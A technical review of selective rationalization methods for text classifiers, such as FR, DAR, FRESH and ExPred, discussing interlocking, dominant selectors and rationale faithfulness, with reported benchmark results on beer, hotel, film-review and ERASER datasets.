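Interlocking can start from any poor rationale, even one unrelated to the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues explain how training can create a connection between the two even if the dataset contains none.

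Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every one contains a dash, so the dash is unrelated to the label. An untrained selector picks the dash as the rationale by chance in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. The predictor receives the dash only in these 100 reviews, and because 60% of them are positive, it learns to treat the dash as a weak sign of a positive review. The selector can now lower its loss by picking the dash more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones, which makes the sign stronger. Removing misleading correlations from the dataset beforehand doesn't prevent this.

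Liu, Niu and colleagues tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, using reviews labeled for aroma. They trained one predictor on full texts and a second on the selections of a selector trained only to pick about 10% of each text, with no incentive to pick useful words. The second predictor classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly, nearly as many as the full-text predictor. On the same selections, the full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate. The researchers conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the second predictor had learned from trivial patterns.

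The second predictor did much worse on new reviews, so memorization probably accounts for much of its 95%. Memorization can still mislead the selector, which learns from the predictor's performance on the training data. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the selections contained, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments.

### An attacker that looks for meaningless patterns

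To counter these patterns, Liu, Niu and colleagues add a second selector, the attacker, in a method called A2I. The attacker picks words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a dash as positive, for example, the attacker can simply pick the dash from a negative review. The predictor then trains to give both labels a probability of 50% for whatever the attacker picked:

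- **Attacker:** minimize cross-entropy(wrong label, predictor(attacker's words))
- **Predictor, in addition to its usual loss:** minimize cross-entropy([0.5, 0.5], predictor(attacker's words))

This could also weaken real evidence, because a negative review may contain a positive phrase. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose a phrase occurs in a share a of positive reviews and a share b of negative ones. If the selector always picks it from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones, the predictor's best probability for "positive" is

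(a + 0.5b) / (a + b).

The probability is about 95% for a phrase found in 50% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. It never falls below 75% as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

The same formula shows that the code is still somewhat useful with the attacker present. A dash that occurs in every review has a = b = 1, so the predictor still gives "positive" a probability of 75%. But the dash now has a loss of about 0.29, compared with 0.05 for the phrase, so the attacker makes real evidence the lower-loss choice for the selector.

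In the experiments, the attacker could usually reverse the ordinary model's predictions. Against the model with additional training, it succeeded about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The attacker's success against the ordinary model doesn't prove that the model relied on trivial patterns, because an attacker can also succeed by picking a genuine complaint from a mixed review.

Liu, Niu and colleagues tested A2I on three aspects of beer, selecting about 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. The selector and predictor were GRUs, a type of recurrent network. Adding A2I to the ordinary model raised F1 in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Each result came from a single run with the same random seed. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues averaged five runs on two beer and two hotel datasets, selecting about 15% of the text. In these tests, A2I beat the ordinary model by only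 0.3 to 1.8 points.

### Slowing the predictor down

A predictor that learns too fast can adapt to poor rationales before the selector has found better ones. The FR paper tested this by training the ordinary model with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a module. When both modules had the same rate, F1 ranged from 46.0 to 58.1. F1 was highest, at 72.9, when the predictor's rate was one fifth of the selector's, and it fell to 34.5 when the predictor's rate was ten times the selector's.

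DR, a 2023 model, turns this into a method by giving the two modules different learning rates. It adds no extra module, but users still have to find the right ratio between the rates. FR is meant to avoid this tuning by sharing most of the network between the two modules. Normally, each module has its own encoder, which turns words into internal vectors, followed by a small output layer. In FR, one encoder processes the full text for the selector and then the rationale for the predictor. Because the encoder also learns from full texts, it should be harder for the predictor to specialize in a few meaningless fragments.

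Liu, Wang and colleagues offer a proof that an ideally trained FR model gives the same output for every rationale containing only uninformative words. If so, a comma and a full stop could not stand for different labels. They start from the fact that adding an uninformative word to a text should not change the prediction, and infer that the selected words and the encoder's internal vectors don't change either. This doesn't follow in general, because different selections can lead to the same prediction and different vectors can produce the same output. The proof is therefore weaker support for FR than the experiments.

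In one experiment, researchers first trained the selector to encode the label by picking the first word of a review for one class and leaving it out for the other. They then trained the whole model on palate ratings. When this code was about 75% accurate, the ordinary model ended with a rationale F1 of 8.8, compared with 51.0 for FR. The ordinary model still predicted the label slightly more accurately (87.6% against 84.8%), even though its rationales were almost entirely wrong.

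FR also performed fairly well when its predictor was initially trained on first sentences. Compared with a normal start, 20 epochs of this training lowered its F1 from 73.4 to 70.6 for aroma and from 67.0 to 52.9 for palate.

### A second opinion from full texts

If a predictor has learned what the words mean, it should also work on the complete review. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, checked this for the ordinary model on hotel reviews.

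| Aspect | Accuracy on the selected rationales | Accuracy of the same predictor on full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Service | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| Cleanliness | 95.5% | 50.5% |

For cleanliness, the predictor labeled every full review negative. It had never been trained on full texts, so some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising. But among five versions of the service model, those with higher accuracy on full texts also had better rationales. The version with 50.0% accuracy had a rationale F1 of 26.3, and the version with 96.0% accuracy had a rationale F1 of 38.2.

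Their remedy, DAR, starts by training a separate predictor on full texts and then freezing it. The selector has to find words from which both this frozen predictor and the ordinary one can infer the label:

selector's loss = ordinary predictor's loss + frozen predictor's loss + penalties for length and breaks.

If the selector picks a dash, the ordinary predictor may learn to treat it as a signal, but the frozen one cannot. A2R's additional predictor trains alongside the selector, so it can adapt to the selector's mistakes. DAR's predictor generalized much better, with an accuracy for service of 97.5% on rationales and 95.5% on full texts. The frozen predictor doesn't prevent a dominant selector, though, because a selector that has already determined the label can get that label from both predictors by picking any word that strongly suggests it.

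In their papers, FR and DAR both use GRUs on the same datasets and select similar amounts of text, close to the length of the human rationales, so their F1 scores are reasonably comparable.

| Dataset | Share of text selected | Ordinary joint training | A2R | FR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 18–19% | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 15% | 58.1 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
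| Beer, palate | 12–13% | 65.5 | 57.4 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 9–10% | 47.1 | 43.1 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 11–12% | 33.5 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 9–11% | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

FR and DAR beat both other models on every dataset, though only slightly on palate. Neither is consistently better than the other, but FR needs one encoder while DAR needs three.

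### Rewarding words that the network can use

Liu, Deng and colleagues change what the selector is trying to achieve. Under the usual mutual information objective, a selector gains little from completing a rationale once part of it already gives the label away. Their method, N2R, rewards the selector for finding words that produce a strong response inside the predictor:

selector's loss = −log(length of the encoder's vector for the rationale) + penalties for length and breaks.

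The predictor still learns from the labels. The idea is that a trained network responds strongly only to certain directions in its input. For example, a network that turns (a, b) into (a, 0) maps (3, 0) to a vector of length 3 but (0, 3) to a vector of length 0, so it cannot use the second input. Liu, Deng and colleagues expect long vectors from words that resemble what the predictor has learned and short vectors from irrelevant words.

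In a test with partly randomized human rationales, the norm of the encoder's vector grew at an increasing rate as real words replaced the random ones. The new objective therefore rewards the selector for completing the rationale.

With GRUs and about 15% of the text selected, N2R had these average F1 scores over five runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary joint training | N2R | Both objectives combined |
|---|---|---|---|
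| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

On aroma, N2R's F1 was also much more stable, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary model. But the objective rewards whatever the predictor has learned to use. If the predictor has adapted to overall verdicts, these may produce the longest vectors, so N2R has no obvious way to undo an interlock that has already formed.

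### One model that explains its own prediction

Interlocking requires a predictor that learns from the selector's choices. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, remove this condition. Their model, RTP, classifies the full text and, in the same pass, gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. During training, it uses the mask for the correct class to create two altered texts:

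- **Rationale version:** m · word + (1 − m) · neutral filler
- **Complement version:** (1 − m) · word + m · neutral filler

The same model then classifies both versions. Training adjusts the masks so that the rationale version leads to the correct label and the complement version gives that label a low probability. As in Hide&Seek, fractional masks allow training with ordinary gradients. The classifier trains only on unaltered texts, so it cannot adapt to poor rationales or learn what the selection means.

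Brinner and Zarrieß also let each word's score influence its neighbors, so that the mask favors longer phrases. In their tests on film reviews, they selected as many words as the annotators had marked. For the other two scores, they counted removals and additions at many different lengths.

| Model | Classification F1 | Agreement with human rationales (F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
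|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| With complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

Comprehensiveness is high partly because the training objective directly rewards removing the evidence from the complement. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, RTP again agreed best with the human rationales (0.416, against 0.264 to 0.286 for the other three models), but its sufficiency score was worse than the ordinary two-stage model's (0.088 against −0.052).

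RTP drops the defining restriction of explain-then-predict models by predicting from the full text, so any word can affect the prediction, including one with a mask value of 0. Brinner and Zarrieß say that RTP solves the dominant selector problem. It does so as predict-select-verify does, by making the decision openly on the full text.

### Why stronger language models chose worse words

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pre-trained language models such as BERT find worse rationales than a GRU, even though pre-training might be expected to help. They compared F1 scores across several designs on beer reviews of up to 120 words labeled for aroma, taking the BERT results from an earlier paper.

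| Design | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT, which adds a guidance module | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

A larger GRU helped in every design, so size alone doesn't explain BERT's poor results. Yuan and colleagues also counted how often the ordinary model predicted the right label from a nearly meaningless rationale. They defined this as one that had at most 20% overlap with the human rationale and a minimum share of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. With BERT, this happened in 47.7% of reviews when the minimum was 30%, and in 12.4% when it was 50%. The rates were significantly lower with a GRU. The 50% threshold gives better evidence, since such words can easily make up 30% of an ordinary English phrase.

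Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to the way BERT processes text. In each of its 12 layers, every word's vector takes in information from the other words. By the last layer, they argue, the vectors have become so similar that the selector can hardly distinguish useful words from useless ones. To test this, they measured how much the vectors within a text vary:

spread = variance in dimension 1 + variance in dimension 2 + … + variance in the last dimension.

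Yuan and colleagues applied this measure to hotel reviews with BERT and two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, each in two sizes. In every model, the spread was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. However, the measure depends on the length of the vectors. Halving the length of every vector cuts the spread to a quarter without making the words harder to tell apart. They do have some further evidence, because the words' attention patterns also became more alike in BERT's later layers.

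To address this, PLMR splits a single BERT model in two. The first seven layers are the selector and the remaining five are the predictor, so words are selected before their vectors become too similar. The selector's last two layers remove words in stages to keep irrelevant words from mixing further with the rest. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and an additional penalty encourages it to do at least as well with the rationale alone.

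For models built on BERT that select 10% of a beer review, Yuan and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| PLMR without the full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remains without the full-text training, so it comes mainly from the changes to the selector. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of layers in the selector and got the best rationales with seven. With fewer layers, the selector captured too little of the text's meaning, while more layers made the word representations too similar and left fewer of BERT's layers for the predictor.

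Whether PLMR keeps the guarantee of an explain-then-predict model depends on what the lower layers pass to the upper ones. In the paper's formula, the predictor receives only the selected words. If the predictor instead received the lower layers' vectors for those words, the vectors would already contain information from the rest of the review, and blanking out the other positions would not remove it.

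Similar vectors are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the selector's feedback can help without dividing BERT. In the DAR paper's test on appearance, the ordinary BERT model had an F1 of 20.5 with 15.8% of the text selected, while DAR had 72.8 with 18.7%. The small difference in length cannot account for the 52-point gap. A complete BERT model can evidently find good rationales if its selector is also trained to choose text that works for a predictor that was never trained on the selector's bad choices.

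## Training the selector and the predictor separately

Interlocking and the codes that two modules develop together both depend on feedback from the predictor to the selector. A pipeline removes this feedback by training the selector first, on its own targets, and training the predictor separately. The selector then needs another way to learn which words matter, and most pipelines use human rationales, according to the survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022).

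### Learning from doctors' markings

*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) presents what the survey calls the first pipeline. The model receives a clinical trial report, about 4,200 words long on average, and a prompt that names a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome. It predicts whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Doctors answered more than 10,000 such prompts and marked the passages that supported their answers.

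The selector learns from these markings to label each sentence as evidence or not, and the predictor receives only the sentences labeled as evidence. The best pipeline had an F1 of 0.42, averaged over the three answers, which was lower than the 0.47 of a network that received the prompt without the article. When the researchers gave the predictor the passages the doctors had marked, F1 rose to 0.74, so the main difficulty was finding the evidence.

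In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues replaced both networks with BERT to make BERT-to-BERT. On the clinical trials, this raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.71. The selector learns to tell marked sentences from randomly drawn unmarked ones. The predictor trains on the same marked sentences rather than the selector's choices. This is a form of "teacher forcing", which means training a later step on the correct output of an earlier one.

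### Perfect evidence in training, imperfect evidence in use

Teacher forcing creates a mismatch between training and testing. During training, every sentence the predictor receives contains the answer. At test time, the selector might give the predictor a sentence about how the hospital recruited its patients, and the predictor must still choose one of the three answers.

In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured the loss in performance using a larger version of the clinical dataset and a BERT-style network trained on scientific text. Their selector passes only the highest-scoring sentence to the predictor.

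| What the predictor receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.511 |
| Prompt and the selector's sentence | 0.780 |
| Prompt and one sentence from the doctors' passage | 0.843 |
| Prompt and the doctors' whole passage | 0.851 |

The selector picked a sentence the doctors had marked only about two times in three, yet the pipeline's F1 was just 0.06 lower than when the predictor was given a sentence chosen by doctors. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the pipeline must have been right in roughly 65% of the cases where the selector missed. That is well above the score for the prompt alone, so many of the unmarked sentences it picked probably contained the finding too. Trial reports often state a result more than once, and the doctors did not have to mark every statement of it.

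The loss of 0.06 has two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. The selected sentence may lack the answer, so that no predictor could recover it, or it may contain useful clues that the predictor handles badly because the sentence looks unlike its training examples. Training the predictor on the selector's own choices would help only with the second problem. *Reason2Decide* (2025) tackles a related mismatch in a model that writes explanations. It first trains the model to explain correct labels, then gradually replaces those labels with the model's own predictions.

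A predictor trained on human rationales cannot learn a code based on the selector's choices, because it is never trained on them. But it can learn the annotators' habits. Someone who marks the reasons for a negative film review knows the review is negative and will skip the compliments. If annotators mark "slow" only when a review is negative, the predictor will treat "slow" as a stronger sign of a negative review than it is in ordinary text.

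### FRESH: a pipeline without human rationales

Jain and colleagues designed FRESH for tasks where nobody has marked any rationales. It obtains them from an ordinary classifier:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and their labels.
2. Use this classifier to score the importance of each word. One version uses attention weights. Another uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a word's vector would affect the output.
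3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the words with the highest scores or the unbroken span with the highest total.
4. Optionally, train a tagger to imitate these selections.
5. Train a new classifier on the selected snippets alone. This is the predictor.

Suppose the scores for the words in "great head and a pleasant color" are 0.30, 0.10, 0.02, 0.03, 0.35 and 0.20, and the model keeps two words. Picking the two highest-scoring words gives "great" and "pleasant". Picking the two adjacent words with the highest total score gives "pleasant color", which is easier to read but omits "great", the second-highest-scoring word.

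The predictor now trains on the same kind of imperfect snippets it receives at test time, which removes most of the mismatch. Some may remain because the scoring classifier has learned from the training texts and may pick out their informative words more reliably than those of new texts.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets and compared it with the jointly trained 2016 model, rebuilt with BERT. For the versions that select individual words, the table gives the average F1 over five random starting points, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

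| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 model | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
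| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

The clearest gain is stability. On SST, the 2016 model's F1 varied by 0.37 depending on the starting point, while FRESH with attention varied by 0.02. FRESH was less stable when it selected unbroken spans on Evidence Inference, where its F1 ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. FRESH also has no penalties to tune, whereas Jain and colleagues searched 20 settings for the 2016 model. But it requires training at least two networks.

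The comparison of average scores may be somewhat unfair to joint training. The jointly trained models tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut these models' rationales to the fixed length at test time. The models' predictors may therefore have received much less text than in training.

The optional tagger did not improve results when it was trained only on the scores. Adding human rationales to its training helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. Dai and Goebel use imitation differently in REKD, where a small model learns from the rationales of a larger trained model while also exploring on its own.

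FRESH's performance also depends heavily on how it scores words. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compared five scoring methods on six datasets. On IMDB film reviews, with only 2% of the text selected, F1 was 87.9 with attention weights scaled by their gradients, 80.4 with plain attention and about 60 with two other gradient-based methods. With the full text, F1 was 91.1.

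They then applied the trained models to other kinds of reviews. With the two best scoring methods, FRESH sometimes came close to a full-text classifier. With scaled attention, a FRESH model trained on short film-review sentences scored 88.1 on Yelp business reviews, slightly above the full-text model's 87.9. When trained on Yelp and tested on the film-review sentences, FRESH scored 59.3, against 86.8 for the full-text model.

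### What people could tell from the snippets

Jain and colleagues also tested how well people could predict the label from the rationale. They took 100 texts each from Movie Reviews and MultiRC and showed every rationale to three crowdworkers, who chose a label and rated their confidence and the rationale's readability. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer.

| Source of the rationale | Movie Reviews, span | Movie Reviews, separate words | MultiRC, span | MultiRC, separate words |
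|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 84% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| 2016 model | 88% | 84% | 57% | 66% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% | 69% | 65% |

With human rationales, accuracy was 99% on Movie Reviews and 87% on MultiRC. The most informative comparison is with random spans, which FRESH beat by only 8 points on Movie Reviews, with 92%, because almost a third of a film review is usually enough to show the verdict, whichever part it comes from. On MultiRC, FRESH's advantage was 4 points, which is within the margin of error for 100 texts.

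The readers found spans more readable than scattered words. On MultiRC, they gave FRESH's spans 3.68 out of 5 for readability and its scattered words 2.50. On film reviews, they rated the 2016 model's spans more readable than FRESH's (4.17 against 3.88).

These ratings measure plausibility, and crowdworkers reading film reviews are lenient judges. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) applied two other extraction methods to decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, and legal experts disagreed with the extracted rationales.

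### What "faithful by construction" covers

Training the selector and predictor in turns weakens a pipeline's protection against the two developing a shared code. *Explainable Information Retrieval* describes one pipeline that retrains them alternately over several rounds, which lets feedback pass between them again.

Even with a single round, the predictor can learn any pattern in the selections. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted FRESH's decisions better than chance from its masks alone. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case with the same structure as FRESH. A full-text classifier labels a review, a selector passes on one word if the label is positive and two if it is negative, and a new classifier learns to recover the label from the snippet. Every module is trained separately, but the new classifier only has to count the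 words, so the words themselves don't explain the label.

FRESH has no rule like this, and its training doesn't reward one. But its scores come from a network that has already learned the task from full texts, so it can still have a dominant selector.

The scores determine whether this hides the first classifier's reason. If the classifier labels a film review negative because of the word "Iran" and the scoring method detects this, "Iran" gets a high score and appears in the rationale, where the reader can see it. If the attention falls on "disappointed" instead, the final predictor receives that word and the rationale omits "Iran". Jain and colleagues count it as an advantage that the scores need not be faithful, since the predictor's only input is the rationale, but unfaithful scores can also leave out the first classifier's real reason.

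This is not a fault in the rationale as a record of which words the final predictor used. That record is exact, whichever scoring method selected the words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected". On this reading, the rationale explains the second stage but not the first.

This limit on what a rationale explains is a serious fault in practice, because people want explanations to answer questions about the whole model, such as whether it exploits gender, an example Jain and colleagues give. A FRESH model that screens job applications could have a scoring classifier that has learned to reject applications containing "she", but whose attention falls on "career break" in those applications and on "led a team" in the others. The final predictor would never receive "she", and every rationale would look reasonable. Yet changing "she"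 to "he" could change the snippet and with it the decision, so it would be wrong to take the rationale as proof that gender played no part.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people must also be able to understand the selector. This still applies when the selector is trained on human rationales, because it processes the full text and imitates markings made by people who already knew the answer.

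### One sentence at a time

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) also does without human rationales, but it replaces the two modules with a single BERT model. The model processes each sentence of a document separately, together with the claim or question, and predicts a label. The sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and its label becomes the model's answer. MIL-BERT later used a similar principle for longer passages.

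Training has to teach the model which sentences deserve confidence. Each sentence i gets a confidence cᵢ, the highest of its label scores, and a prediction loss ℓᵢ. The model turns the confidences into weights that add up to 1 and minimizes the weighted loss:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ), total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ.

As in Gumbel-softmax, the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the top candidate. Take the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, which the document supports. The model also considers an empty candidate, the claim with no sentence. With τ = 1, the calculation might be:

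| Candidate | Score for "supported" | Score for "refuted" | Confidence | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crawford married four times." | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A sentence about her later life | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| No sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The total loss is about 0.15, compared with 0.51 if the weights were equal, so training favors high confidence where the prediction is right and low confidence elsewhere. Because the weights must add up to 1, the model can't lower the loss by ignoring every sentence.

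Glockner and colleagues compared this model with the BERT-to-BERT pipeline. They also tried a version that learns from both human rationales and labels. The rationale scores measure sentence-level agreement with human rationales.

| Model | FEVER, label F1 | FEVER, rationale F1 | MultiRC, label F1 | MultiRC, rationale F1 | Movie Reviews, label F1 | Movie Reviews, rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
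| Full-text BERT | 90.2 | – | 67.3 | – | 90.1 | – |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | 87.7 | 88.0 | 63.3 | 41.6 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| Sentence selection, labels only | 90.1 | 79.7 | 65.2 | 21.4 | 53.3 | 40.4 |
| Sentence selection with human rationales | 90.7 | 91.9 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 85.6 | 72.6 |

On FEVER, the model trained from labels alone predicted as well as full-text BERT and better than the pipeline, although it agreed less with the human rationales. It failed on film reviews, where it recognized 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. A negative review may praise the actors for four sentences and then say that the film "ultimately fails". To fit the label, the model has to learn either to treat praise as negative or to give clear praise little confidence, and both make it worse at classifying other reviews. FEVER documents don't cause this problem, because each contains evidence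 for the claim or against it, but not both.

The MultiRC result is suspicious for a different reason: one sentence was nearly enough to match full-text BERT, even though the questions require several. The selected sentences often shared many words with the question or the proposed answer, which suggests that the model used word overlap as a shortcut. Glockner and colleagues also removed the human rationales from the passages and reran full-text BERT. It still classified 82% of the false answers correctly but only 28% of the true ones, so it apparently predicts "false" when support is missing, and no single sentence can be the rationale for such a prediction.

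On FEVER, a model can guess the label from the claim alone, because certain phrases are more common in true or false claims. Glockner and colleagues therefore used a test set that pairs claims with new evidence so that such phrases no longer help. On this set, F1 fell to 65.1 for the model trained from labels alone and to 64.5 for full-text BERT. On the ordinary data, the model trained from labels alone rarely chose the empty candidate, so the sentences probably contributed something. But the model receives the claim with every sentence, so the claim's wording may still have decided the answer, even though the selected sentence is the only part of the document used to predict it.

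## ExPred: predicting, explaining and predicting again

FRESH takes its rationales from a classifier trained on the task but not on rationales marked by people, while BERT-to-BERT uses a selector trained only on those human-marked rationales. Zhang and colleagues built ExPred to train one selector on both the task and the human-marked rationales.

### The complaint about earlier models

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier models make poor use of human rationales. Jointly trained models such as HardKuma learn from texts and labels, without using what annotators marked. The pipeline of Lehman and colleagues uses the markings, but its selector gets no feedback about the labels, so Zhang and colleagues argue that its rationales serve the later prediction poorly. They acknowledge one earlier attempt to use both rationales and labels, in which DeYoung and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing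 with human rationales to the loss of the 2016 model.

The complaint is about training, not about what the predictor receives. The two are easy to confuse in ExPred because it has two predictors. One takes the full text as input and is used only to help train the selector. The other takes only the rationale and produces the model's answer.

### How the model works

The first stage is a single BERT network with two small networks, called heads, on top. BERT turns every token into a list of 768 numbers and produces one more list to represent the text as a whole. In fact-checking, it receives the claim and the passage together.

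- **The label head** predicts the label from the list that represents the whole text.
- **The rationale head** runs a GRU over the token lists and then gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so this head also merges the pieces back into words.

Errors from both heads adjust the shared BERT network, an arrangement known as multi-task learning. The loss is

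L = L_task + λ · L_exp,

where L_task is the label head's loss, L_exp is the rationale head's loss and λ sets the balance. The rationale head's loss compares its probability pᵢ for each of the n words with the annotators' decision tᵢ, which is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise:

L_exp = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · cross-entropy(pᵢ, tᵢ).

Without the weights wᵢ, a selector could get a low loss by selecting nothing, because annotators leave most words unmarked. Each weight is the inverse of the share of words with the same marking. If annotators marked 10 words out of 100, a marked word has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and an unmarked one has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, so the two groups count equally. This follows Zhang and colleagues' description in words. Their printed formula instead multiplies by the number of words in each group, which would favor the unmarked words, so it is probably a misprint.

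In the second stage, ExPred replaces every unselected word with a full stop. Take the claim that the San Francisco Bay Area contains zero towns. The passage states that "the nine-county bay area contained many cities, towns, airports" and more. If the selector picks four words of this, the next network receives something like

. . . . . contained many cities . towns . .

The full stops keep the selected words in their original positions. A separate BERT network, the final predictor, learns to predict the label from this masked text. The selector gets no feedback from the final predictor.

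The final predictor trains only on examples that the label head classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues added this filter because a first stage that misclassifies a text may also select misleading words. They don't apply it to validation or test texts, where the true label would not be available in practice. At test time, the model also discards the label head's prediction.

### The results

Zhang and colleagues tested ExPred on the three ERASER tasks introduced earlier. In the table, "label" is the F1 of the predicted labels averaged over the classes (macro F1), and "overlap" is the F1 of the selected words against the human rationale. Dashes mark cases with no meaningful overlap score. The 2016 model has dashes because its training degenerated.

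| Model | Movie Reviews, label | FEVER, label | MultiRC, label | Movie Reviews, overlap | FEVER, overlap | MultiRC, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPred | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.348 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
| ExPred, answer of the label head | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.718 | 0.348 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
| ExPred without the label head | 0.814 | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.142 | 0.801 | 0.609 |
| 2016 model | 0.920 | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.322 | – | – |
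| 2016 model with penalty based on human rationales | 0.914 | 0.719 | 0.655 | 0.285 | 0.234 | 0.456 |
| Pipeline of Lehman and colleagues | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.614 | 0.139 | 0.523 | 0.140 |
| BERT-to-BERT | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.633 | 0.145 | 0.812 | 0.412 |
| BERT on human rationales | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.759 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT on the full text | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.708 | – | – | – |

ExPred's rationales match the human ones more closely than any competitor's. Its lead over the next best is small on film reviews and FEVER (0.026 and 0.025) and large on MultiRC (0.184). It also predicts labels better than the four competitors on FEVER and MultiRC. On film reviews the 2016 model predicts labels slightly better, but it selected 431 words per review on average, more than half of a typical review, while ExPred selected 86.

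The competitors' figures should be treated with some caution. Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.285 on film reviews for the 2016 model with the added penalty, but elsewhere in the paper they say it found only 3.3% of the human rationale, which would limit the overlap to at most 0.067. The two figures must come from different runs, which is possible because the paper takes competitors' results from ERASER where it can.

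ExPred's low overlap on film reviews is partly due to the data. Annotators marked the evidence more fully in the test reviews, at about 241 words each, than in the training reviews, at roughly 70. A selector trained on the shorter rationales will select too little. Even if all 86 words ExPred selects were in the human rationale, the overlap would be only about 0.53. BERT is also limited to 512 tokens, so ExPred cannot process the end of an average film review, which has 774.

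In any case, overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### What each part of ExPred contributes

The name promises that predicting the label twice is useful. The table allows a separate check of each prediction:

| Difference in label F1 | Movie Reviews | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPred compared with ExPred without the label head | +0.101 | +0.099 | −0.027 |
| ExPred compared with its own label head | +0.031 | −0.013 | −0.020 |
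| ExPred compared with BERT on the full text | +0.021 | −0.022 | −0.010 |

Training the selector on the labels improved the final prediction on two of the three datasets. Predicting again from the rationale did better than the label head only on film reviews. The test set there has 200 reviews, so a difference of 0.031 corresponds to about six reviews, and Zhang and colleagues report a single figure for each model rather than an average over several runs. On the other two datasets, anyone who wanted only the most accurate label would stop after the first stage. The better argument for the second stage is that it restores the restriction on the predictor's input with little loss of accuracy.

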